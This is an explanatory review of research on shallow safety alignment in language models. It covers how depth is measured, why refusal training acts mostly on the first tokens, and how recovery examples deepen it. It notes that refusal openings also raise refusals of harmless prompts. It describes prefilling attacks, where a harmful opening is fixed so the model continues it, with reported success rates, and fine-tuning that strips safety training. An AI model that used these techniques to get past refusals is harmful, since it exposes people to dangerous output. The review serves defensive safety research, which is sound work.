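# How deep safety training should reach into a language model's response, and why the best depth is still unknown

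## What safety depth means and how it is measured

Safety depth is how far into a language model's response safety training still controls what the model does, measured in tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model produces one at a time. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and the models mostly do so when asked directly. In many models, though, the training acts almost entirely on the opening words of the response. A person who gets the model past those words, for instance by writing the first half-sentence of the reply for it, often receives the rest of the harmful answer. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment. Deep safety alignment is training that lets a model return to safe behaviour after a harmful response has begun. Nobody has shown how deep safety training needs to reach, partly because researchers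 mean several different things by depth.

### How a model writes and how developers train it

A language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given a request and the response so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of each token's probability given the request and the tokens before it. This procedure does not depend on who wrote the earlier tokens, so if a user or an attacker fixes the opening of the response, which researchers call prefilling, the model continues from there.

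A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers use some combination of three methods to turn it into an aligned model, which helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones.

In supervised fine-tuning they collect example responses and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that each token of each example becomes more probable. For a harmful request the example is a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model writes its own responses, a second model that has learned people's preferences scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, writes the safety part of this as minimising

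λ · (expected harm) + (divergence from the base model)

where λ sets how heavily harm counts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the scoring model. It works from pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and compares the model in training with a frozen reference copy. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, give the loss for one pair as

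−log σ( β · [ log( model(safe) / reference(safe) ) − log( model(unsafe) / reference(unsafe) ) ] )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. The loss falls as the safe response gains probability relative to the unsafe one.

None of these objectives contains a term for depth. Each rewards a good response as a whole, and a model can get most of the reward from the first few words.

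### The evidence of 2024

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They worked with two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each available in a base and an aligned version. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether the responses were harmful. The models are now outdated, but almost all later work on depth starts from these experiments.

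On HEx-PHI, the aligned Llama began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then prefilled similar phrases in the responses of the base models, which had no safety training.

| Opening that the base model had to continue | Llama-2-7B: harmful responses | Gemma-7B: harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
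| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting the Llama base model's response with the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. People who write those words seldom go on to give the harmful information, and a base model learns that pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by changing only the first few tokens and relying on patterns the model has already learned for the rest.

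Refusal openings still have this power over newer models, and they can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports that a fixed refusal opening brought Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to 99.0%, as scored by a model judge. The same opening raised refusals on one set of harmless prompts from 10.0% to 29.0%.

Do aligned models really take the shortcut? To find out, Qi and colleagues walked the aligned and base versions along the same harmful answers and compared them at every step. They had obtained the answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At position k both models receive the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token v. The KL divergence at that position is

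D(k) = Σ aligned(v) · log[ aligned(v) / base(v) ]

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the aligned model puts weight on tokens to which the base model gave little. For both families the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Far enough into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

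Prefilling the aligned models with the first k tokens of those answers raised the attack success rate, the share of test cases that end in harmful output, from near zero to over 50%. For the aligned Llama, the rate was 42.1% after five tokens, 51.5% after ten and 57.0% after forty, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase.

A two-part example from the same work gives the logic in its purest form. Split a harmful response into its first token and the remainder. Its probability is

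P(response) = P(first token) × P(remainder, given the first token)

Suppose that training drives the first factor to zero and leaves the second at one. The product is then zero, so the model never produces this response on its own and will pass any test that only checks whether the response appears. But because the second factor is still one, anyone who supplies the first token will get the rest of the response with certainty.

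No real model is this extreme, but the pattern persists beyond the models of 2024. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token in refusals and harmful answers. For both kinds of text, this probability rose sharply after the opening positions and stayed high, so the newer base model can also continue a refusal once one has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested aligned models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, by prefilling their responses with harmful text. With 25 tokens of prefill, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 remained resistant to longer prefills, but it refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens.

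### Four measures

The curve of D(k) against position is called the KL profile, and it is the most common picture of depth in this literature. On this measure, a model is shallow when the curve starts high and drops fast. Lyu and colleagues defined this formally with two conditions. Before some position t₁, the aligned model closely matches the responses in its training data. After some later position t₂, it is nearly indistinguishable from the base model, so a harmful opening longer than t₂ should lead it to continue with harmful content. The definition captures the shape of shallow alignment but sets no upper limit on t₂. Taken literally, it would also classify a model as shallow if its safety training remained effective for five hundred tokens before it reverted to the base model's behavior.

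A high curve can also mean that training has changed the model for every kind of text. To check for this, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, plots the profile on both safety data and general data. The divergence stays high along the response on safety data and low on general data, which is better evidence of safety depth than the safety curve alone.

Kumar and colleagues use a narrower quantity, the per-token suppression of harmful text. They take an unsafe response from a dataset and compute, at each position t,

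δ(t) = log unaligned(next token) − log aligned(next token)

where "next token" is the one that actually comes next in the unsafe response. A positive value means that safety training has made this token less likely. KL divergence takes in the whole vocabulary, while suppression concerns the single token that continues this particular text. The two are related. If the unsafe text came from the unaligned model itself, the expected suppression at each position would equal the KL divergence in the reverse direction, from unaligned to aligned.

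They averaged δ over 200 unsafe responses on three models of eight to nine billion parameters, each with its built-in refusals removed before training. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with their own method, which orders the training pairs from easy to hard. If the logarithms are natural, a harmful token typically became about 27 times less likely with standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely with their method.

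Recovery probability is the chance that a model returns to safe behaviour after a given harmful opening, which is closer to what anyone deploying a model cares about. Young defines it as the probability that the next token belongs to a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". A model is recoverable to depth T if this probability stays above a chosen threshold at every position up to T, for almost every harmful opening in a chosen collection.

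In experiments, researchers more often let the model write and then examine the output. Zhang and colleagues fix the first d tokens of a harmful answer, have the model generate 50 more, and search those 50 for phrases such as "I cannot". Qi and colleagues similarly plot attack success against prefill length, but they count harmful outputs instead of refusals.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) tracks a similar signal as the model writes. At every step, it measures the balance between compliance and refusal by taking the model's average score for a list of compliance words and subtracting its average score for a list of refusal words. In one example, the open model Mistral faces the same harmful question under two attacks. The balance tipped towards refusal at token 5 under the attack that failed, but not until token 42 under the one that succeeded. A final verdict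 of "harmful" does not show that the model shifted towards refusal too late. Across 720 attacked responses, the average balance over the first five tokens correctly ranked a random pair of one successful and one failed attack about 77% of the time. However, the method relies on fixed word lists, which poorly matched the refusal signal inside the network for one of the four models.

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety depth" to mean the position in the training samples at which the refusal appears. Qi and colleagues' remedy, for example, included training examples with up to 100 harmful tokens before the refusal, so its trained depth is 100. Developers choose this depth before training, whereas the other three are measured afterwards. A model trained to depth 100 may fail to recover at token 100, or may still recover at token 300.

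All four measures describe depth along the response. They don't directly measure the more familiar kind of depth in neural networks, the number of layers that process each token. The two are easy to confuse because some researchers have looked for "safety layers", where a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Every token passes through every layer, whatever its position in the response, so Zhang and colleagues could read the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 15 at different positions. They also found that a simple classifier could detect harmful content from internal states deep into responses that the model would have continued without intervention. A safety signal may therefore exist in the layers at a position where the output shows no safety depth. Young points out that no theory connects the two kinds of depth.

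### Why the measures disagree

Two of the measures can differ greatly even at a single position. Suppose the base model opens a harmful answer with "Sure" half the time, and training removes that token and scales up the others in proportion. The trained model's KL divergence from the base model at position one is then log 2, a modest 0.69 or so, while the suppression of "Sure" is infinite.

A more serious difficulty is that a model uses the same weights at every position, so training that alters the first tokens also shifts the probabilities at later positions such as token 80. According to Young, this side effect is uncorrelated with harm beyond the harm horizon, the position after which later tokens no longer affect whether the response counts as harmful. Young therefore predicts that an aligned model will differ measurably from its base model at late positions while its recovery probability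 stays about the same as the base model's. If this is right, a raised KL profile late in the response is not by itself evidence of deep alignment.

The prediction rests on a mathematical idealisation with a sharp horizon and only gentle pressure against harm, and Young proposes testing it by measuring both quantities on the same model. There are already signs that KL divergence picks up style as well as safety. *EOPSA* (2026) classifies the tokens on which a student model and its teacher diverged most. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of them and carried 48.3% of the total divergence, so slightly more than half of the divergence came from function words and other stylistic tokens. The student and teacher came from a particular training scheme, so the exact proportion may not apply to aligned and base models. But there too, a model that has merely learned a new tone will show a high KL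 profile.

Suppression can also mislead. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, standard DPO made the next harmful token far less likely at positions 20 to 100, yet prefilling attacks still succeeded against those models in 34.2% to 60.0% of cases. Making one wording improbable leaves other wordings of the same instructions available, and suppression measured along a fixed text does not show what the model would write instead. The two measures are still related, since the curriculum method that raised suppression to 9.0 also lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks to between 15.3% and 29.1%.

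Measured depth also depends on which model the aligned model is compared with. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. The paper plots the trained model's divergence from two references. Divergence from the original model, which answers straight away, is large from the first token and stays large throughout. Divergence from the original model with the new instructions in its prompt spreads over the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades during the reply. The first curve looks like deep alignment, while the second shows that the training itself acted mainly on a short stretch before the reply. Both curves are correct, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of what the training did.

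Papers also differ in the text and formula they use. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the divergence in both directions and compares the base model with a copy of itself given an extra passage about harm as context. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence in one direction only, between the aligned and base versions of a model, on harmful answers from another model. Each choice is defensible, but values from different papers can't be compared, even at the same position in the response.

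### Different requests, different depths

Safety depth depends on the request as well as the model. Answers to a request for a dangerous recipe and a request for a fake news story may become harmful at quite different points, and the training data may have covered one kind of request and hardly touched the other. Young notes that a model may be deeply aligned for the prompts it was trained on and shallowly aligned for new ones, and that the theory has no principle for combining the profiles of many prompts into a single depth.

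Experimenters mostly average recovery rates across openings, which is convenient but can hide large differences between topics. Suppose one model always recovers from a 100-token harmful opening on half of all topics and never on the other half, while another recovers half the time on every topic. Both have an average recovery rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose the topic will find the first far easier to break. Young's definition of recoverability instead requires the threshold to hold for practically every opening in the collection, so a single topic on which the model falls short can reduce its measured depth to almost zero.

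Results vary with the kind of request. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Google's Gemma 2 that had received extra training to recover mid-response. They began every response with 500 harmful tokens, and the model's refusal rate ranged from 47.0% on one benchmark to 61.3% on another. Kumar and colleagues did not measure depth by topic, but found that after standard DPO, the harmful response rate was 29.7% in categories that were rare in the training data and 16.5% in well-covered ones. A report of safety depth should at least give the spread across kinds of request. It is still unclear which single number should be the headline, if one is needed.

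### What counts as a refusal

Two of the measures, the KL profile and suppression, are computed directly from the model's probabilities. To measure recovery rates and attack success rates, a person or a program has to judge the model's outputs.

A keyword check is the way to judge responses that takes the least compute. It searches for refusal phrases and counts every response without one as compliance. It therefore misses a recovery when the model drops the harmful task by changing the subject, and it wrongly records one when the model writes "I cannot recommend this" and then lists the steps. It also misses refusals that begin after the search window ends, such as one that starts at token 60 when the window is 50 tokens.

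*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, collected from two Llama models using an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to the request. One of the team also labelled every response by hand and found 48 successful attacks. Keyword matching missed 7 of these and added 27 that the human labels did not count. The method counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so the 7 it missed must have contained one alongside the harmful content. The team illustrates the opposite error with a request for fake news, which the model answered with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla.

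Trained classifiers and model judges assess a response's content, and they make different mistakes. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, missed 21 of the 48 harmful cases, many of them misinformation, and flagged 6 others. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 and flagged 45 others, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs. Flagging refusals is a particular problem for research on depth, because a model that recovers halfway through a harmful answer will often name the thing it now declines to explain. GPT-4o performed best when given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cutoff also matters. One judge's scores from 1 to 5 gave an attack success rate of 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did. All of this relies on a single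 annotator's labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point and not as the truth.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger audit, compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on outputs from several attacks and four models, and finds the judges on average only slightly better than chance. By contrast, the GPT-4o-mini judge used by Kumar and colleagues agreed with people on 93.0% of 200 responses. The samples explain much of the difference. The audit had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removes the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. Its result therefore applies to doubtful cases, and a response that starts harmful and then turns into an apology is almost by definition one of them. The audit also cites earlier work in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

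These errors do not cancel out when one compares models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case from an earlier jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Ma and colleagues found only moderate correlation among the judges they compared, and they report their results under six of them, which seems like the minimum to expect.

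Unlike an ordinary safety test, a test that prefills a 100-token harmful opening guarantees that the full response contains harmful text, whatever the model does next. A judge that reads the whole response may therefore mark a perfect recovery as a failure, while one that reads only the continuation may miss how much harmful text the reader has already received. Researchers have to decide which text to judge before they can interpret a depth in tokens.

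"Make the training deeper" is still an imprecise instruction. It doesn't specify how far into a response safety training should reach, how to measure that depth, which requests it applies to, or how many needless refusals and how much lost ability are acceptable in return.

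## Why ordinary safety training acts mainly on the first tokens

The depth of a few tokens is a by-product of ordinary training, not something developers chose. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how it arises. Some imply that more careful training would make alignment deeper, while others imply that no amount of careful training could.

### Situations the model never meets

Qi and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2024. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate responses that people wrote, and people write refusals that begin with the first sentence. Hardly anyone would write half a page of bomb-making instructions and then stop and refuse. The training data therefore contain many examples of continuing a refusal at token 80, but almost none of abandoning a harmful answer at that point.

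In RLHF the model learns from its own responses, which could in principle include some that start to comply with harmful requests. But once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost stops producing them. If it refuses 999 times in 1,000, then about ten of 10,000 sampled responses to harmful requests start to comply, and only those ten provide any information about what the model does next. If the model always refuses at once, training never penalises what it would have written after starting to comply.

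*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) mathematically analyzes a similar trap for models that lose points for wrong answers and may decline to answer. As declining becomes nearly certain, the training signal from the reward and the pull of RLHF's usual KL penalty both shrink to nothing. A penalty with the two models swapped inside the KL formula does not fade, and it keeps the model answering at some minimum rate. In safety training, developers want the model to refuse harmful requests, but near-certain refusal also stops it from learning about what it would write if it did not refuse, and the usual penalty does not restart that learning.

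Qi and colleagues' explanation leaves open whether longer training would eventually reach the later tokens, since even one compliance in a thousand adds up over enough samples. Young argues that for part of the response it would not.

### Harm information and the harm horizon

Young assumes a function that scores a finished response for harm, from 0 to 1, and gives expected harm the weight λ in the training objective. The argument follows the expected harm as the model writes. Let

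h_t = the expected harm score, given the first t tokens

where the expectation runs over all the ways in which the model itself might continue. After "I cannot" this value is probably close to 0, and after "Sure, here is how" it may be close to 1. Before the first token it equals the model's average harm on the request, and after the last token it equals the actual score. Each token in between can move it up or down, but the average move is zero, because the current value already averages over the tokens that might come next.

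Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared move:

I_t = E[ (h_t − h_{t−1})² ]

Moves at different positions are uncorrelated, so the values of I_t add up to the total variance of the harm score. I_t therefore measures how much position t contributes to whether the response turns out harmful.

Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the objective changes fastest. Young's central theorem splits the gradient of expected harm by position:

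gradient of expected harm = Σ_t E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(token t | earlier tokens) ) ]

The term with ∇ is the change in the weights that most raises the log-probability of a given token, and the covariance is taken over the tokens the model might choose at position t. Training can shift probability away from tokens that lead to more expected harm than others. If every token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

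Safety training acts mainly on the first tokens even though a bad score applies to the whole response. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF usually applies the score at the end, and penalising a single response makes all its tokens less likely, including the late ones. Over many samples, though, the effects on late tokens cancel. If the response will be harmful whichever word the model picks at token 80, every choice gets the same penalty, so on average training doesn't favour any word over another. Late in such a response, the only effect that doesn't cancel is that of the KL penalty, which applies at every token and keeps the model close to its reference.

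The harm horizon is the smallest k for which the first k tokens determine the harm score. Young proves that the first k tokens determine the score if and only if I_t is zero at every later position, and that those later positions then contribute exactly zero to the gradient of expected harm.

For example, take a response with two steps. At step one the model refuses with probability 0.9 and otherwise complies, and step two is everything after that. If compliance is always harmful, expected harm starts at 0.1 and moves at step one to 0 if the model refuses or 1 if it complies. The harm information is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 at step one and 0 at step two, because step one has already determined the harm. If compliance is harmful only 80% of the time, expected harm starts at 0.08 and moves to 0 or 0.8, which gives 0.0576 at step one. After compliance it moves again, from 0.8 to 0 or 1,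 which gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.016 at step two. The table adds two more cases, calculated the same way.

| Chance of refusing at step one | Chance that compliance turns out harmful | Harm information, step one | Harm information, step two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 0.0882 | 0.00099 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.0576 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.0063 | 0.0016 |

Only the top row has a horizon of one step. At 99%, step two still matters in principle, but it has about one-ninetieth as much harm information as step one. As the model learns to refuse (bottom row), the information at both steps falls to about a tenth, although compliance is just as dangerous as before.

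For cases without a sharp horizon, Young proves only upper limits. The gradient at a position can be at most proportional to the square root of I_t. When λ is small, and if each position had its own parameters, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model at that position could be at most proportional to λ² × I_t. Young describes this as KL divergence tracking harm information, which slightly overstates the result. The limit keeps positions with little harm information near the base model, but positions with a lot of it could stay near the base model too.

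### Slow and impossible are different problems

The example shows two obstacles to deep alignment that are easy to confuse. In the bottom row, the model rarely reaches step two, and in the top row, it has nothing to learn from step two. More training can overcome only the first obstacle.

Young's formula for the best possible model shows why. Without any added penalty, the ideal probability of the final token is proportional to

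base probability × exp(−λ × harm score of the finished response)

If step two is a single token, the base model is harmful 80% of the time after complying, and λ is 5, then the ideal model is harmful only 2.6% of the time after complying. This holds whether the model complies one time in ten or one time in a million, because when it complies less often, the expected harm and the KL penalty at step two shrink in equal proportion. The problem that Qi and colleagues describe therefore slows training but would not change the final model if training ran forever. Real training stops long before that, so the model's behaviour at step two stays close to the base model's.

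If compliance is always harmful, the formula leaves step two unchanged from the base model, for every λ and any amount of training. This is the basis of Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". The argument holds only beyond the horizon.

The strict horizon is the point after which no possible continuation could change the score. A model with an ordinary output layer gives every token some probability, so the score is not settled just because the model is almost certain to keep complying. "Sure, here is how to" has not harmed anyone yet, and most judges would pass a response that went on to decline. Once the response contains a complete working recipe, a later apology does not undo the harm. For many requests, then, the strict horizon must lie well past the first five tokens. The zero-gradient theorem alone therefore cannot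 explain why the effect of training fades so early. The softer result can explain it, provided that a model which starts to comply nearly always continues, as in the row for 99%.

The score may also be settled earlier in the response than it should be. Young lists this among the limits of the theory, and there is some evidence for it. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained scoring models on preference data with the end of every response cut off. (This is a different team from the one that named shallow alignment.) On one common dataset, a scoring model trained on full responses reached 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench, a test of such models. Training on the first 40% of each response gave 76.4%, and training on the first quarter gave 69.9%. On another dataset, training on the first half gave 72.2%, compared with 66.0% for full responses.

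Much of what makes one response preferable evidently appears early, or can at least be predicted from the early part. But these datasets cover preferences in general, and 40% of a long answer can be well over a hundred tokens. The result makes it plausible that scoring models have a shortened horizon, but it doesn't show that the horizon is anywhere near as short as five tokens.

### Predictable tokens teach little

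Lyu and colleagues attribute shallowness to autoregressive consistency, their term for a language model's tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. The base model can already continue a refusal that has begun, so training on the later tokens has little left to correct. This explanation does not rely on the concept of harm.

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's logit equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore 0.99 when p = 0.01 and 0.01 when p = 0.99. If the base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability and the tokens after it probabilities near one, almost all the learning happens at the opening.

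Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem under a strong assumption. For every ε, however small, there must be a position after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, in both the refusals and the harmful answers of the training data. Each later token's contribution to the gradient is then smaller than

C × √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. The same bound covers DPO, because its gradient consists of the same kind of terms. The proof extends to many training steps by induction: a model that has barely changed at late positions is still consistent there, so the next step barely changes it either.

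Lyu and colleagues tested two Llama base models on responses to 256 harmful instructions, and the average probability of the actual next token levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would work equally well, and that the result supports a soft version of their assumption.

That is a fair description of text, but the theorem can't be weakened in the same way. With ε = 0.5, the bound is 2C, which is larger than any token's gradient could be, so it doesn't limit the gradient at all. If late refusal tokens have an average probability of 0.5, they still receive half the maximum simple push on average. A refusal has many more late tokens than early ones, so their combined push need not be small.

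A better reading, consistent with Qi and colleagues' point about missing examples, is that training on these later tokens mostly teaches wording, such as whether to say "I cannot help with that request" or "I cannot assist with this". The later tokens always follow a refusal opening, so training on them has little effect on what the model does after a harmful opening.

The theorem is also limited to training that moves the model's weights only a short way. The permitted learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps, which keeps the total distance the weights can travel below a fixed bound. The theorem therefore does not rule out that longer training could reach further into the response.

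### Incomplete learning at later positions

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of safety training on late tokens to their position. They propose that late tokens depend on longer contexts, so their gradients weaken as they pass through the network. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term. On this view, safety training starts to change the model's preferences along the whole response, but the change remains incomplete at later positions.

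Neither cause obviously produces the effect. A model uses the same weights at every position, so there is no separate set of early weights that could receive a larger share of the update. Measuring the size of the gradient from each position's own loss term would test the idea directly. Bach and colleagues define this quantity but report only KL divergences and token counts.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Bach and colleagues find the familiar pattern, with KL divergence falling from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within twenty tokens. They also count "base-favored tokens", which the base model rates as more probable than the aligned model does. On harmful prompts with adversarial openings, they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from position 15 on, compared with 30 and 25 on harmless prompts. Most were line breaks, brackets and other formatting. They treat such tokens as signs of unfinished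 learning. But these are by definition tokens that the aligned model makes less likely, so a high count is at least as good a sign that training had an effect. The counts also come from comparing the base model of one Llama release with the aligned model of the previous release, which may explain some of the differences.

In their most telling experiment, they lowered the logits of base-favored tokens as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated text, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of an attack that fixes the first four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on ability tests changed by no more than a point or two. The small difference that training makes after the opening therefore favors safe responses, and amplifying it is enough to restore refusals. "Incomplete" is thus a good description of the training's effect on later tokens. An earlier version of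 the paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), calls the pattern inevitable under autoregressive training, which is much more than these results can show.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Qi and colleagues did measure gradients by position, but while undoing safety training, by fine-tuning the aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful answers. The gradients were by far the largest at the first few tokens, where the model's loss was also highest, and six steps raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 87.9%. An aligned model assigns low probability to a harmful opening, but much higher probability to the rest of the answer once the opening is in place. The measurement supports the link that Lyu and colleagues propose between how improbable a token is and how much the model learns from it, although their theorem assumes more certain predictions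 than real models make.

This evidence does not separate the effect of surprise from the effect of position, because the surprising tokens all came early. Training examples in which a refusal follows fifty harmful tokens do separate them, and models learn from such examples. Models can evidently learn at late positions when the training text contains something unexpected there.

Ma and colleagues found a divergence around their model's explicit decision, which supports the idea that training acts where harm is decided. When they overwrote the decision, the reply could become safer or less safe, so the decision carries much of the harm information. Training's effect was concentrated at the decision, but training also made the reply that followed a given decision safer.

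These explanations are more compatible than the papers suggest. If a model reliably continues what it has begun, its first tokens determine what follows, so later positions will hold little harm information. The consistency Lyu and colleagues describe would therefore help explain why Young's harm information is concentrated early. The missing examples explain why ordinary data don't change this pattern.

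### Can better optimisation deepen alignment?

Young's result concerns harm scored on the model's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO use fixed responses, and this changes the mathematics. For each pair, DPO raises the log-probability of every token in the safe response and lowers that of every token in the unsafe one, with a common weight of

β × σ(−β × k)

where k is how much further the model now separates the pair than the reference does. DPO does not average over the alternatives the model might have chosen, so the cancellation behind the zero-gradient theorem never takes place. Token 80 of an unsafe answer gets a push even if token 20 had already settled the harm. Under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF share the same best model, and Young's conclusion would then return. A few thousand pairs and a few passes through them are a long way from ideal conditions.

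DPO's training signal also fades as the model separates the preferred response from the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the factor σ(−βk) that scales the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start to below 0.01 once the separation, k, reaches 50. Any tokens can supply that separation, so if the model can get it from the opening, the gradient on the rest of the response shrinks too.

The curriculum method of Kumar and colleagues, which raised suppression well into harmful responses, keeps the DPO loss but replaces the reference with the current model between stages. Each replacement resets k to zero and so restores the full weight. A moving reference might count as a new objective, in which case the result would not bear on Young's claim. However, they also tested a variant that kept the reference fixed and changed only the order and pacing of the examples. Prefilling attacks succeeded 6 to 15 percentage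 points less often against it than against standard DPO, depending on the model. Better optimisation of the same objective therefore helped after a harmful opening. They did not report suppression by position for this variant, so it is unclear how deep the improvement went.

Young's claim holds as a theorem about one objective beyond a strict horizon, but it is too strong as a statement about safety training in general.

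The theory also leaves open whether ordinary training sometimes improves late recovery by accident. Young proves that training's side effects on late tokens are uncorrelated with harm, but harm no longer varies beyond the horizon, so nothing there can correlate with it. Even a side effect that made the model apologise at every late position would count as uncorrelated.

### No term selects a depth

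The standard objective has a strength setting, λ. Raising it increases the pressure at each position in proportion to the harm information already there, so positions with no such information get no added pressure. Longer training and better ordering can move the model further, but they do not target particular positions. The resulting depth depends on how the scoring model rates responses, how well the base model already predicts the training text, and when the developers stop training.

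The ordinary training objective doesn't help a developer choose how deep safety training should reach. Suppose two models always refuse at the first token, but one would recover from a harmful opening of 20 tokens and the other from one of 200. If they are otherwise identical, they get the same score. A developer who wants a particular depth therefore has to add training examples in which the response turns from harmful text to a refusal at chosen positions, or an extra term in the objective, such as the recovery penalty Young proposes.

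## Training a model to recover from a harmful opening

The most direct way to teach a model to abandon a harmful answer is to train it on answers that do so. People rarely write such text, so Qi and colleagues used a program to assemble what they called safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer, followed immediately by a refusal, even in mid-sentence. In their illustration, the reply to a request for bomb-making instructions names a first chemical to gather and then continues, without a full stop, "I cannot fulfill your request."

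### The training objective

Qi and colleagues adjusted the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

α · average[ −log P(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of the harmful answer) ]
+ (1 − α) · average[ −log P(original answer | ordinary request) ]

The safety term, on the first line, shrinks as the model gives the refusal more probability after the harmful opening. The harmful tokens are only context, so the training does not make the model more likely to write them. Once a refusal has begun, the model can already predict most of the rest, so the example changes the model most at position k + 1, where the refusal starts. Because the probabilities at that position sum to one, raising the probability of the refusal's first token lowers the probability of the next harmful token.

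The usefulness term, on the second line, keeps the model from changing in other ways. Its requests come from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, and its answers come from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training starts from that same model, so the term has almost no effect at first. Once the safety term has changed how the model replies, the usefulness term pulls the model back toward its original answers.

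For the safety term, Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in their tests. They generated the refusals with the original model and the harmful answers with a copy of it whose safety training they had undone.

### Which settings fix the depth

Each time a safety example came up in training, k was zero half the time and otherwise drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. The weight α was 0.2, implemented by filling each batch with 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones. Training went through the 256 safety examples ten times.

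These figures imply 160 updates and 2,560 safety examples. About 1,280 of those had no harmful opening and trained the first position of the response. The other 1,280 were spread over a hundred opening lengths, or about 13 for each, so the first position received about a hundred times as many examples as any later one. The limit of 100 sets how deep the training reaches, but the 50% share and the number of passes determine how many examples the model sees at each length.

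Qi and colleagues justified few of these choices. They wanted the harmful continuation to be improbable after any number of harmful tokens, or at least up to "a sufficiently large k", but they didn't say how to determine what is sufficient. They set α to balance the two kinds of data and reported no other value. They varied the limit of 100 and the 50% share, but always made all lengths equally likely. They didn't base any of the numbers on an estimate of how long an attacker's opening would be or how far into an answer the harm occurs.

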